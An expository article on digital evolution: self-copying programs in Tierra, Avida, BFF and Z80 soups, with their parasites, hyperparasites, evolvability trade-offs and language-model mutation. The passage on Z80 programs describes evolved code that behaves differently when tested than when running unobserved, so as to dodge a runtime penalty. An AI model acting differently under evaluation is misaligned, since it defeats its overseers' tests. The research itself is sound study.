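# How populations of self-copying and self-modifying programs evolve: parasites, species and sexual selection

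## Programs that copy themselves, and what makes a population of them evolve

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself inside a simulated computer, with occasional errors. Some errors change how fast or how reliably the program copies itself. Later copies inherit these errors, so a population of the programs evolves by natural selection in the ordinary biological sense. Researchers have run such populations since the 1950s, mostly to watch evolution under conditions they could control and repeat. The field is called artificial life.

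A program's genome is the part that its copies inherit, usually its sequence of instructions. The programs in an experiment live and meet in a shared memory called the soup, and a line of programs linked by descent is a lineage. A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the word more broadly, for anything in the universe that gets copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, he called replicators "active" if they have some influence on their own chance of being copied. Self-copying programs are active replicators.

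### What natural selection requires

According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the most commonly cited summary of these conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three principles: individuals in a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in what they contribute to later generations. His 1978 restatement, which is easier to apply, requires variation, heredity, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring. Neither version mentions genes or cells, and Lewontin stressed that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance. On that reading, programs made of machine instructions can meet the conditions as well as organisms with DNA can.

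The biologist Thomas Ray produced the best-known translation into software around 1990, in a simulated computer called Tierra. In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, processor time stands in for energy and memory for space. Each program occupies a block of memory and takes turns getting a small slice of processor time. The hand-written ancestor has a genome of 80 instructions. Heredity comes from its copying loop, which copies those instructions one at a time into a new block. Variation comes from errors that Ray added on purpose. The system flips one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 of the ancestor's offspring contains a copying error. It also flips bits throughout memory at a lower rate.

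Besides noise, variation can come from self-modification, in which a program changes its own code, or its successor's code, as it runs. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) distinguishes these two sources in Avida, a later system, where sometimes a program's own commands produce an altered copy and sometimes the simulated machine makes an error that the program can't control.

Small differences in code then lead to unequal numbers of offspring. The Tierra ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each copy after that. Suppose a mutant needs only 650 per copy. Ignoring the slower first copy, the ancestral population doubles 8,130 / 813 = 10 times while each program executes 8,130 instructions, and the mutant population doubles 8,130 / 650 ≈ 12.5 times. One ancestor becomes 2^10 = 1,024 programs, and one mutant becomes about 2^12.5 ≈ 5,800. Copying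 with one-fifth fewer instructions has made the mutant population about 5.7 times as large as the ancestral one.

That calculation doesn't depend on shortage. Lewontin gave the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If their division times differ, natural selection is already under way. Tierra's soup does fill up, at about 375 programs of the ancestral length, which a single ancestor reaches after between eight and nine doublings. A routine that Ray named the reaper then removes programs to make room. If both types are equally likely to be removed, the ratio of mutants to ancestors still grows about 5.7-fold over every ten ancestral copying times. A lone mutant among 374 ancestors would make up about three-quarters of the soup after forty ancestral copying times, provided it doesn't die early by chance.

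Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population that evolves even though its two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, because one reproduces twice as fast. This is close to the normal case for programs, since the mutant above makes one copy per cycle, as its ancestor does, but finishes each cycle sooner. Offspring therefore have to be counted over a fixed period. Other populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection keeps several variants in balance.

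### Fitness and score

The fitness of a program variant is the number of copies it leaves in its environment. A score is a number that a designer assigns to a program for some quality, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. Fitness and score can coincide, and they do by design in a genetic algorithm, a common technique that stores candidate solutions as data. The experimenter's software scores each candidate, copies the high scorers, alters the copies slightly and repeats the process. As Ray pointed out, the candidates have no mechanism for copying themselves, and the simulator copies whatever passes its selection step.

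Ray classed this as artificial selection and thought that it could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions." *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes the same distinction, noting that without self-reproduction, somebody has to design the selection by hand. The contrast goes back to Darwin, who compared natural selection with the breeding of dogs and pigeons. In software, too, breeders choose what gets copied, whereas in uncontrolled evolution that depends on which programs survive and spread.

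Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built at Caltech in 1993, falls between the two. Each program copies itself by allocating memory, copying its genome there instruction by instruction, and dividing, but the experimenter can also reward useful behaviour. As Adami explains in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, every program receives a basic ration of processor time in proportion to its length, so that long genomes are not at a disadvantage, and gets a bonus if it reads numbers from its surroundings and outputs the result of a logical operation on them. Avida rewards 78 such operations. Runs usually begin with an ancestor of 20 instructions that can only replicate, and readily produce programs several hundred instructions long that perform a good fraction of the rewarded operations.

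In Avida, the designer's score thus gives a program extra processor time. It does not replace fitness, since a program that computed well but copied itself badly would still die out. Fitness also cannot be determined from the code alone. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* notes that the only way to learn whether an Avida program can replicate is to run it. The paper compares this difficulty to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will ever stop, for which a general method has been proven impossible.

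Systems differ in how much of the copying a program must do for itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that in systems like Tierra the organism copies only its description, and the virtual machine turns that description into a working program. The program contains the copying loop, but the virtual machine allocates memory, decodes instructions and separates the copy from its parent. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) compares 32-byte programs whose self-copying emerged during the run with programs whose copying was hard-wired by the experimenters. In one emergent program, whose task is to add one to a number, a single block-copy instruction copies a nine-byte working core into the neighbouring half of memory. When the experimenters supply that step, no variant can gain by copying itself faster or lose by copying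 itself badly, which removes a large part of what natural selection could act on.

### Parasites, species and mates among programs

A parasite is a program that uses the code or processor time of another program, called its host, to reproduce. The test is to run the suspected parasite with and without the host, because a parasite should fail, or do much worse, when alone. Biologists usually add that the parasite must harm the host. In a full soup it generally does, since every extra parasite takes up memory that the host's offspring could have occupied, but the amount of harm needs to be measured. Usage varies on this point. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, call the Tierra programs that ran other programs' copying code "cheaters", and note that Ray had called them parasites.

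Speciation is harder to recognise. Copying errors keep any soup full of slightly different genomes, so variety alone is weak evidence of it. A species here is a cluster of lineages that stays distinct, either because it lives differently from its neighbours or, where programs recombine (build an offspring genome from pieces of two or more parents), because hybrids do badly or never appear. Without recombination, only the first criterion applies. Ray mostly measured diversity by counting genome lengths, reasoning that programs of different lengths would have some difficulty recombining if they were sexual. Length is a convenient way to count types, but a difference in length is weak evidence that two types live differently.

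Sexual selection arises from differences in success at obtaining mates. Among programs, it would require that they recombine their code, that some become partners more often than others, and that a heritable trait spreads because programs with it get more partners. A trait that spreads because programs with it copy themselves faster is not sexually selected, even if the population exchanges code all the time.

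The evidence for each of these processes falls into one of three categories: the process arose unprompted, it arose after the experimenter built in the means, or nobody observed it. Avida's parasites fall into the second. Fortuna and colleagues describe how experimenters implement them as programs that live inside host programs and run on processor cycles taken from the host. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logical tasks. Any resistance and counter-resistance that evolve afterwards may still arise unprompted.

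The grade "unprompted" applies when nobody wrote a rule for the process itself, even though the system's other rules affect whether it can occur. For example, Tierra's operating system prevents programs from overwriting each other's blocks but allows them to read and execute them, and Ray said explicitly that such choices determine which interactions are possible, including parasitism. "Not seen" is informative only where the process could have occurred. Adami writes that Avida's designers deliberately held back sexual crossover until they understood asexual populations, so nobody could have found sexual selection in those populations.

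### From number organisms to language-model agents

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments on artificial organisms at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953, 1954 and 1956, on a computer with about five kilobytes of memory. His organisms were made of whole numbers in a row of 512 cells. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he explains that numbers which merely copied themselves and mutated had adapted to their surroundings but never became anything more complex than numbers. He therefore changed the rule so that in each generation a number n moved n cells to the right, or to the left if it was negative. If it landed under a cell that had held a different number m, a second copy of n appeared m cells from where the original had stood. A number therefore needed other numbers in order to multiply. Mutations came from collisions between numbers.

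Under this rule the numbers settled into patterns that reproduced as wholes. One of them, (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0), lost its elements one by one when Barricelli ran it alone. When placed beside the pattern (1, −1), it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its neighbour. Barricelli called it a parasite and reported that parasitism was so common that runs often ended with the parasite killing off its host and then dying out itself. The reproduction rule did prompt this in a sense, because it made every number depend on others. But no rule provided for one pattern to live at the expense of another, so the parasites belong in the unprompted grade.

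Barricelli also found recombination. When (9, −11, 1, −7) met (5, −11, 1, −3), the sequence (5, −11, 1, −7) could form at the boundary between them. He reported lineages that branched into species unable to interbreed. Without intervention, one primitive variety would take over the whole row within a few hundred generations, collisions would stop producing mutations, and evolution would cease. Barricelli avoided this by applying different mutation rules in different stretches of the row and by swapping segments between parallel runs, though he admitted that he did not fully understand why it worked.

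Other early attempts failed. In *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (1985), Dewdney retells the story of Frederick Stahl, who put self-copying, mutating "creatures" into the memory of an IBM 650. Stahl gave up after a run in which a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature.

Dewdney's real subject was Core War, a game he had described in *Scientific American* in 1984. Two players each write a program in a simple language called Redcode, and a simulator runs both in a circular memory of several thousand cells, alternating one instruction from each. A program loses when it can no longer execute, typically because its opponent has overwritten a vital instruction. *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* explains that people write the programs, which then fight unaided. Many of the programs copy themselves, but they do not evolve because the game has no source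 of heritable copying errors. Redcode would also be poorly suited to evolution because it has so many possible instructions. Ray calculated that some versions have about 10^11, counting the numbers embedded in the instructions, compared with 32 in Tierra.

In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) described a system that later became known as Coreworld. They added random errors to Redcode's copy instruction and rationed the computing resources available in each neighbourhood of memory. Every human-written program, including tournament entries, proved too brittle to last. When resources were plentiful, mixtures of copy instructions and "split" instructions, which start new threads of execution, sometimes took over. The copy instructions spread both kinds through memory while the split instructions kept them running. In one run, these two instructions filled more than a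 third of the memory after about 100,000 updates. Such a mixture passes on its composition but not the order of its parts, which is a weak form of heredity, and Rasmussen and colleagues conceded that evolution got stuck after a few stages. They also remarked that in their one-dimensional world "everything that meets has sex", meaning that neighbours could not touch without altering each other, so they exchanged code without selecting mates.

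Adami blames Coreworld's troubles on programs that overwrote their neighbours whenever they tried to copy themselves. Tierra removed the problem by giving each program a block of memory that no other program could write to, but parasites soon evolved there. Avida then gave each program a separate memory, which made experiments cleaner and blocked the route Tierra's parasites had used to reach their hosts.

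All of these later systems except Coreworld normally start from an ancestor that somebody wrote. Other researchers have studied whether self-copying can appear without one. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, who have rerun Barricelli's experiments, trace this work in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), through Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba system of 1996 to a soup of random code in which self-copying programs emerged in 2024. The newest populations consist of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools. These agents pass on a prompt, a piece of code or a set of model weights to their successors.

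## How self-copying code arises and rewrites itself

BFF, the soup of random code in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), contains no hand-written copier, so any self-copying has to arise by itself. BFF is based on Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language with eight instructions.

### The BFF soup

The soup contains 2^17 = 131,072 programs, each a tape of 64 random bytes. In each round, the system pairs tapes at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the 128 bytes as one program, which may change any of them. It then cuts them in half and returns both halves to the soup. A limit of 8,192 steps stops endless loops, and a low rate of background mutation changes bytes at random. Nothing scores the tapes, and their number never changes, so code can multiply only by overwriting other code.

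Ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. Four move two pointers, called heads, along the tape. Two raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two are brackets that form a loop. The remaining values do nothing when executed but can serve as data. Because instructions and data share one tape, a program can rewrite itself and its neighbour while it runs.

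One copier that emerged in the soup works through the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start on the first byte, and each pass through the loop has four steps:

- `{` moves the write head one place to the left. On the first pass, this takes it round to the last of the 128 bytes.
- `.` copies the byte under the read head to the write head's position.
- `>` moves the read head one place to the right.
- `]` sends execution back to the start of the loop, unless the read head has reached a zero.

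After 64 passes, or 256 steps, the second tape holds the first one written backwards. Reversal would break most programs, but this copier is a palindrome, with a mirror image of its loop at the far end of the tape, so its reverse is the same program. The partner's original contents don't affect the copy, because the loop overwrites them before the read head reaches them. But if the copier comes second in the pair, the partner's code runs first and may destroy it.

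Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since a soup full of copies shrinks far more than one full of random bytes. In 1,000 runs, copiers took over about 40% of the soups within 16,000 rounds. To check whether lucky starting tapes explained this, they did 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, which is long enough for a copier present at the start to spread. Copiers took over in only three. A hand-written copier planted in the soup took over in 22% of such short runs, so lone copiers don't fail often enough to explain why there were so few takeovers. Mutation wasn't necessary either, since copiers still took over about 50% of the soups within 16,000 rounds when mutation was switched off and the sequence of pairings was fixed in advance. They conclude that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

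The programming language strongly affects whether self-copying code arises. In one variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the neighbouring tape, and copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier the experimenters could write is 60 bytes long, and none arose from random code even after billions of executions. None arose in a modified SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte copier either. Hand-written copiers often spread in both versions of SUBLEQ, so the difficulty lay in producing the first one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest copier explains much of the difference between languages, but not all of it.

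### Finding copiers and spreading them

These figures record only takeovers, so they omit any copier that appears and soon dies out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore developed a test for individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, moves the resulting copy into first place next to fresh random bytes, and repeats this for five generations in several independent chains. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied consistently. The test let them compare the soup with randomly generated programs that had never interacted. They mainly used a BFF dialect with a single copy instruction, and got very similar results in other dialects.

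| Where the programs came from | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| The BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Sampling all byte values equally is about six times slower than running the soup, but making half of the bytes instructions is roughly 10 times faster than the soup. Knierim and colleagues calculate that adding the value 64, which makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape apart, raises the advantage to 25 times. They seem to have compared against the soup's 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction yields two programs to test, so the advantage is about 53 times when measured in programs tested.

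Fresh sampling replaces every byte of a program, while an interaction in the soup changes only one or two in a hundred. For a closer comparison, Knierim and colleagues also let isolated programs mutate slowly, with each byte having a 1-in-100 chance of changing at each step. When they drew new bytes from the half-and-half mix, they found one copier per 4.1 million programs, slightly better than the soup. When all byte values were equally likely, they found one per 440 million, which is almost 90 times as many programs as the soup needed. Random change therefore matches interaction only if the mix of bytes is suitable, though choosing the half-and-half mix requires knowing no more than which bytes are instructions.

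These results overturn the idea, which Knierim and colleagues draw from the 2024 paper, that interaction is an especially good way of finding copiers. But they don't show that the copiers in the 2024 soups arose without interaction. Takeovers there were at least as common without mutation, and slow mutation with all byte values equally likely finds copiers far more slowly than the soup does. Copiers also need interaction to spread, since they multiply by writing over other programs.

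Complex copiers might arise by combining pieces of code that earlier programs had assembled. In a further experiment, Knierim and colleagues tracked such combinations and cancelled any interaction that built on too many earlier ones. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Even when programs could not copy bytes directly and could change them only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs had produced a copier after 50 million rounds.

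### Copiers that also have to work

BFF is a toy language, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also saw copiers emerge from random code for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* gave Z80 programs tasks as well. It divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n² + n. An emulator first runs a program alone on up to three inputs. If all three answers are correct, the program interacts with a partner with a probability of 1, minus a deduction for running time. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. Correct answers therefore give a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still has to do the copying.

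The first copiers to spread used a method called Load–Push. They load two bytes into a register and push them onto the stack, a storage area that in this set-up begins at the far end of the joined memory, so each push writes into the partner's half. Without a loop, a full copy takes a chain of load and push instructions that fills the whole tape. This left the copiers no room to solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could. Copiers based on LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. A working LDIR copier can be as short as four bytes, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew as these copiers took over.

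Robustness to mutation helped LDIR copiers win. The experimenters put each type of copier through one, four or eight cycles of mutation and copying, and at every level the LDIR copier was the most likely to end up still copying perfectly. This is probably because a random change to a 32-byte tape misses a four-byte copier seven times out of eight, whereas every byte of a Load–Push copier belongs to the chain. LDIR copiers replaced Load–Push copiers even without tasks, but tasks made the change considerably faster. Programs without tasks always interacted when paired, so a lack of opportunities to interact can't explain their slower change. When the experimenters disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a longer copier took over instead, using a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time, but it took over reliably only when there were tasks. Without them, the replacement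 was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

The deduction for running time lowers a successful program's chance of interacting in proportion to the steps it used in the test. As the experimenters raised the deduction, programs used fewer steps in the test, mainly because they stopped as soon as they had an answer. More surprisingly, programs in a minority of runs also evolved to behave differently when tested and when paired. A register called D holds the input, a number from 0 to 15, during a test, but starts at zero during pairing. Some programs evolved a branch that halted them only if D was not zero. Others skipped their copying routine in the test, where copying takes 32 to 46 steps and produces no offspring. In two of the published programs, the processor reads the same two bytes as part of an address when D is not zero, and as the LDIR instruction when D is zero.

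A detail of the set-up let programs tell the two situations apart, and the penalty on running time made this useful to them, although nobody had rewarded it directly. Programs that halted only in the test became more common as the penalty rose, though the correlation was weak (0.21 over 800 runs).

Solving the harder polynomials depended on occasional migration between niches. A program's partner was normally a neighbour in its own niche, but in 5% of pairings it came from anywhere in the population. No niche got beyond linear polynomials without this migration, and the population also did worse on the harder tasks when migration occurred in half of all pairings. Runs that devoted the entire population to one task at a time solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even when the experimenters gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Occasional migration allowed programs that had solved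 an easier task to seed a niche that had a harder one. The experimenters then traced a common route between tasks and used it as a fixed training sequence. Populations trained this way did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than those trained on a simple progression from easy to hard.

Programs solved more of the hard tasks when they didn't have to copy themselves. With hard-wired copying, they solved quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, against roughly 50 to 60% for self-copiers, and cubic tasks in 21 to 31%, against 4 to 7%. Self-copiers reached the same solutions by more varied routes, and raising the mutation rate in the hard-wired system did not make its routes as varied. But these results give someone who breeds programs for a purpose little reason to let them copy themselves.

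### How the method of copying affects later evolution

Avida programs have separate memories, so Avida researchers looked for spontaneous copiers by testing random genomes one at a time. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* describes 170 copiers found among 3 billion random genomes of three lengths. All but about 3% of the copiers more than doubled their fitness within 1,000 generations, and the paper classes the rest as evolutionarily sterile. A second test rewarded new logical operations. Only one of the ten populations started from the usual hand-written ancestor evolved any, the worst result among the copiers of its length. Experiments that start from that ancestor may therefore be a poor guide to what copiers in general can do.

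In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) traced differences in evolvability to how the programs copy themselves. They kept genome length fixed at 15 instructions and found 75 self-copiers among a billion random genomes. Of these, 53 systematically miscopied themselves, but their offspring could still reproduce and eventually gave rise to exact copiers.

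To copy itself, an Avida program has to get its read head and write head 15 instructions apart. In 62 of the 75 copiers, the write head jumps straight to the right place. LaBar and colleagues call this the hc type, after the symbols for two of its instructions. Twelve copiers, of the fg type, first run through their copying loop 14 or 15 times just to move both heads forward, then send the read head back to the beginning and start copying. The last copier combines elements of both types. If the copying loop has L instructions, V of which are copy instructions, the fittest hc copiers need 15 − L + 15L/V steps to reproduce, and fg copiers need 15L more. With a loop of five instructions, one of them a copy instruction, hc copiers need 85 steps and fg copiers need 160. A mutation that adds a second copy instruction to the hc loop reduces the 85 steps to about 54. This improvement is harder for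 the fg type because its loop needs at least two mutations to grow.

As expected, the hc type evolved faster copying. But only 26 of the 62 hc copiers evolved a new logical operation in at least one of ten populations, compared with 10 of the 12 fg copiers. LaBar and colleagues then let every copier evolve for speed alone and repeated the test with its fittest descendant. This time only 7 hc copiers evolved a new operation, while the fg type did as well as before. Mutations that sped up copying had taken over the parts of the genome where new operations might have evolved.

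The trade-off disappeared when genomes could grow. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues tested all 209 billion possible genomes of eight instructions, the shortest length at which Avida programs can copy themselves, and found 914 copiers. These belonged to the same two types as in the earlier study, and single mutations could not turn one type into the other without passing through a genome that couldn't copy itself. This time the fg type improved more overall, and only it evolved new operations. C G and colleagues think genome growth probably explains the difference from the earlier study. The Z80 tape, like the genomes in that earlier study, has a fixed length, and the compact copier won there partly because it left room for other code.

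All 914 copiers also competed in a single population, in 200 separate runs. In about 65% of the runs, the winning lineage descended from one of three genotypes, all of the fg type. So if copiers arise often, the fittest will probably found the later population, but if they are so rare that the first has no competition, its way of copying may determine what can evolve afterwards.

### Brittle code

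All of these programs ran on simulated or emulated machines. Ray (1995), in *The Virtual Computer*, argued that a random change to a real computer's machine code is almost certain to produce a program that doesn't work, a property called brittleness. Ray also used a virtual machine for safety, because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

In *The Genetic Language* (1995), Ray suspected that much of the brittleness comes from numbers embedded in instructions. A jump instruction, for example, usually contains the exact address to jump to. With these numbers included, real machine languages have between tens of thousands and billions of distinct instruction patterns, whereas DNA has 64 codons. A random swap between patterns is less likely to produce something meaningful when there are billions of them.

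Tierra's language has 32 five-bit instructions, so every five-bit pattern is valid. No instruction contains a number, so a program that needs one builds it in a register by flipping the lowest bit and shifting the bits to the left. *The Tierran Language* (1995) explains that jumps use patterns instead of addresses. Two instructions, NOP_0 and NOP_1, serve only as markers. If a jump is followed by the markers 0, 0, 0, 1, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary sequence, 1, 1, 1, 0, and continues from there. If it finds none within a set distance, it ignores the jump. The search can end inside another program's code, which made Tierra's parasites possible.

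Ray acknowledged that nobody knew which of these features made the language evolvable. Three further languages also evolved, to different degrees and in different patterns, and Ray couldn't explain why. The later Z80 results suggest that tolerance of errors may matter more than the absence of numbers. Z80 instructions contain numbers and addresses, yet Z80 code still evolved from random bytes. In those experiments, the emulator cut off endless loops and wrapped every address round to somewhere inside the joined tapes, whereas a stray address on an ordinary computer can crash the program.

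Measurements on ordinary software also suggest that Ray's "almost certain" was too strong, at least for some kinds of change. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to 22 programs, including widely used tools such as grep and bzip2. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests. Weak tests explain only part of this, since more than 20% still passed even for small sorting programs whose tests exercised every instruction. The edits were gentler than flipping bits because they copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions without altering any of them internally.

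Most random edits broke the software, but selection can act on the rest. Starting from a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, Schulte and colleagues applied successive random edits and kept only variants that passed every test. They reached variants 250 edits away from the original, and the variants became more tolerant of further edits along the way. This required a reliable test after every step, and passing meant only that a program still worked, not that it had improved.

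### Language models as a source of variation

A language model can propose edits that take account of what the code does. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues argued that models trained on code and its revision history can approximate the changes a human programmer would likely make. They used such a model to mutate programs and generated hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world absent from the model's original training data.

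*Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared random edits with a language model's edits on real Java code. With the two more informative prompts, 292 and 230 of the model's edits passed all tests, against 166 and 91 for two standard kinds of random edit. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the gap is probably larger now. This weakens the obstacle that led Ray to design a new language, because a lineage of programs in an ordinary language can usually vary without breaking if something in the loop can call a model.

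The model's edits in the Java experiment were less varied, though, with the random methods producing over 50% more distinct edits than the model did with one of those prompts. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) examined what happens when a model repeatedly edits the same program. They used a small language for steering an agent around a grid and accepted every valid edit without selection, so any pattern had to come from the source of the edits. Each chain ran for 300 edits. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of edits led back to a program structure that had already occurred, often in a cycle of two or three forms. Most of the remaining variety came from small substitutions, such as "left" for "right". The rate of convergence depended on the prompt and the model, but convergence occurred with all of them. Randomly replacing parts of the program produced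 no comparable convergence.

Selection might push a population out of such cycles, and larger languages contain more programs for it to reach, so the figures may not apply to ordinary software. But Gurkan and colleagues point to similar convergence in full evolutionary systems, including Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes Core War programs. Designers of such systems have long added mechanisms that preserve variety. Lehman and colleagues did so from the start, with an algorithm that kept the best program of each of many kinds, not just the best overall.

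## Parasites in Tierra

Much of the code that selection favoured in Tierra used other programs. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, recalls expecting to spend years improving the system. But on 3 January 1990, the first night that the hand-written ancestor ran freely, short programs that relied on their neighbours' code appeared and quickly dominated the soup.

### The soup and its rules

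In most of Ray's experiments, the soup held 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block of memory and can request a second one to copy itself into. When it executes a "divide" instruction, the second block becomes an independent program with its own simulated processor.

A routine called the slicer gives each program turns on the processor, and the experimenter chooses how the length of a turn depends on the length of the program. Equal turns favour short programs because they have less to copy, and making turns proportional to program length roughly cancels this advantage.

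The reaper has its own queue and removes the program at the top whenever memory is more than about 80% full. Newborn programs join at the bottom, so the oldest generally die first. A program that makes an error, such as searching for a pattern that isn't there, moves up one place unless the program above it has made more errors. According to *Tierra Tutorial* (Ray and Hart, 1999), a program moves down one place when it successfully requests memory or divides. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but leaves the code there until another program overwrites it.

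Ray generally let a program's searches for marker patterns extend 200 to 400 instructions, several times the length of the ancestor. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 are markers, arranged in twelve groups of four. It reproduces in four steps:

- It finds the pattern 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
- It requests a block of memory of that length.
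- It calls its copy routine, which is labelled 1100 and takes up most of the second half of the program. The routine copies one instruction per pass until it has copied them all, and then returns.
- It divides, and jumps back to request another block without measuring itself again.

### One flipped bit

The first parasite that Ray describes results from a mutation in instruction 42, the third of the four markers that label the copy routine. Flipping its lowest bit changes the label from 1100 to 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. A program born with this mutation finds a false end halfway along and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring therefore contains only instructions 0 to 44 and lacks the working part of the copy routine. Ray named genotypes by their length and order of appearance, so this parasite is 45aaa.

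45aaa cannot reproduce on its own. It measures itself correctly and requests a block of memory, then searches for a copy routine labelled 1100, which its own code lacks. If a neighbour within range has an intact routine, the search finds it, and the parasite's processor runs it, because Tierra lets programs execute each other's code. The processor still holds the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite. The return instruction then sends the processor back to the parasite, which divides and starts again. Ray's listing of the ancestor implies that even the 80-instruction mutant needs a neighbour, because it still has a copy routine but can't find it under the wrong label.

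*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) calls this informational parasitism, because the parasite uses the host's code but its own processor time. The host loses nothing directly. Ray noted that it suffers only from competing with a program that reproduces faster.

How fast a parasite reproduces relative to the ancestor depends on how the slicer allots processor time. The ancestor's copying loop executes 10 instructions for each one it copies, so copying the parasite's 45 instructions instead of the ancestor's 80 saves 350. A parasite that always finds a host therefore needs about 463 instructions per copy, against the ancestor's 813. With equal turns, it makes 813 / 463 ≈ 1.76 copies for every one the ancestor makes. With turns proportional to length, it gets 45/80 as much processor time, and the ratio falls to about 0.99. This fits Ray's observation that soups favouring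 small programs generally contained many parasites.

The mutation that creates 45aaa should be fairly common. At Ray's usual rates of copying error, this bit flips in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 births, and a full soup of ancestors executes roughly 4 to 10 million instructions to produce that many births. Random bit flips throughout memory, at a rate of one per 10,000 instructions executed, hit the same bit in some living program about once every 8 million instructions. Together, copying errors and random flips should produce the mutation about once every 3 to 5 million instructions. In practice, parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) says that the laptop used for most of the development ran just over 12 million instructions an hour, so the wait was usually well under an hour.

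### Resistance and a way around it

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions became dominant for long periods. Parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. To check that these hosts were resistant, Ray placed a single parasite, 45aaa, between two copies of one such host, 79aab. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In the same test with the ancestor as host, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely.

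Ray did not explain how 79aab resists. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the general process, which Ray called a bit-string race. A host escapes if the label on its copy routine no longer matches the pattern that parasites search for, and a parasite regains access by evolving a search that matches the new label. The host must also change its own call or lose access to the routine, so this defence normally needs more than one mutation.

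A parasite of 51 instructions, 51aao, overcame the resistance of the host 79aab. It was a direct descendant of 45aaa, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. When Ray put 51aao and 79aab together, they settled into a stable cycle. Fourteen other parasites of the same length failed against this host, so the extra length alone could not explain 51aao's success.

### Hyperparasites, social programs and cheaters

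A hyperparasite, Ray's term for a program that exploits parasites, evolved next. This 80-instruction program, 80gai, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions and could capture the processor of any parasite that used its copy routine. Ray traced this ability to two changes. First, the copy routine ends by jumping into the hyperparasite's own reproductive cycle instead of returning to the program that called it, so the parasite's processor begins running that cycle. Second, the hyperparasite measures itself again after every copy, which the ancestor never does, and this replaces the parasite's address and length in the captured processor with its own. The parasite gets one copy of itself, and from then on its processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

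A hyperparasite can reproduce alone, so the processor time it takes from parasites is extra. The parasites can't survive the loss, and in Ray's soups hyperparasites drove them to extinction and took over completely.

With the parasites gone, neighbouring programs were close relatives with very similar code. Under these conditions, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups. One of them, 61acg, has 61 instructions. After making a copy, it has to return to its own beginning to measure itself again, but it searches for a pattern that occurs at its end. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the search finds the pattern at the end of that neighbour, and the processor then runs off the end of the neighbour into the beginning of 61acg. 61acg cannot reproduce without such a neighbour.

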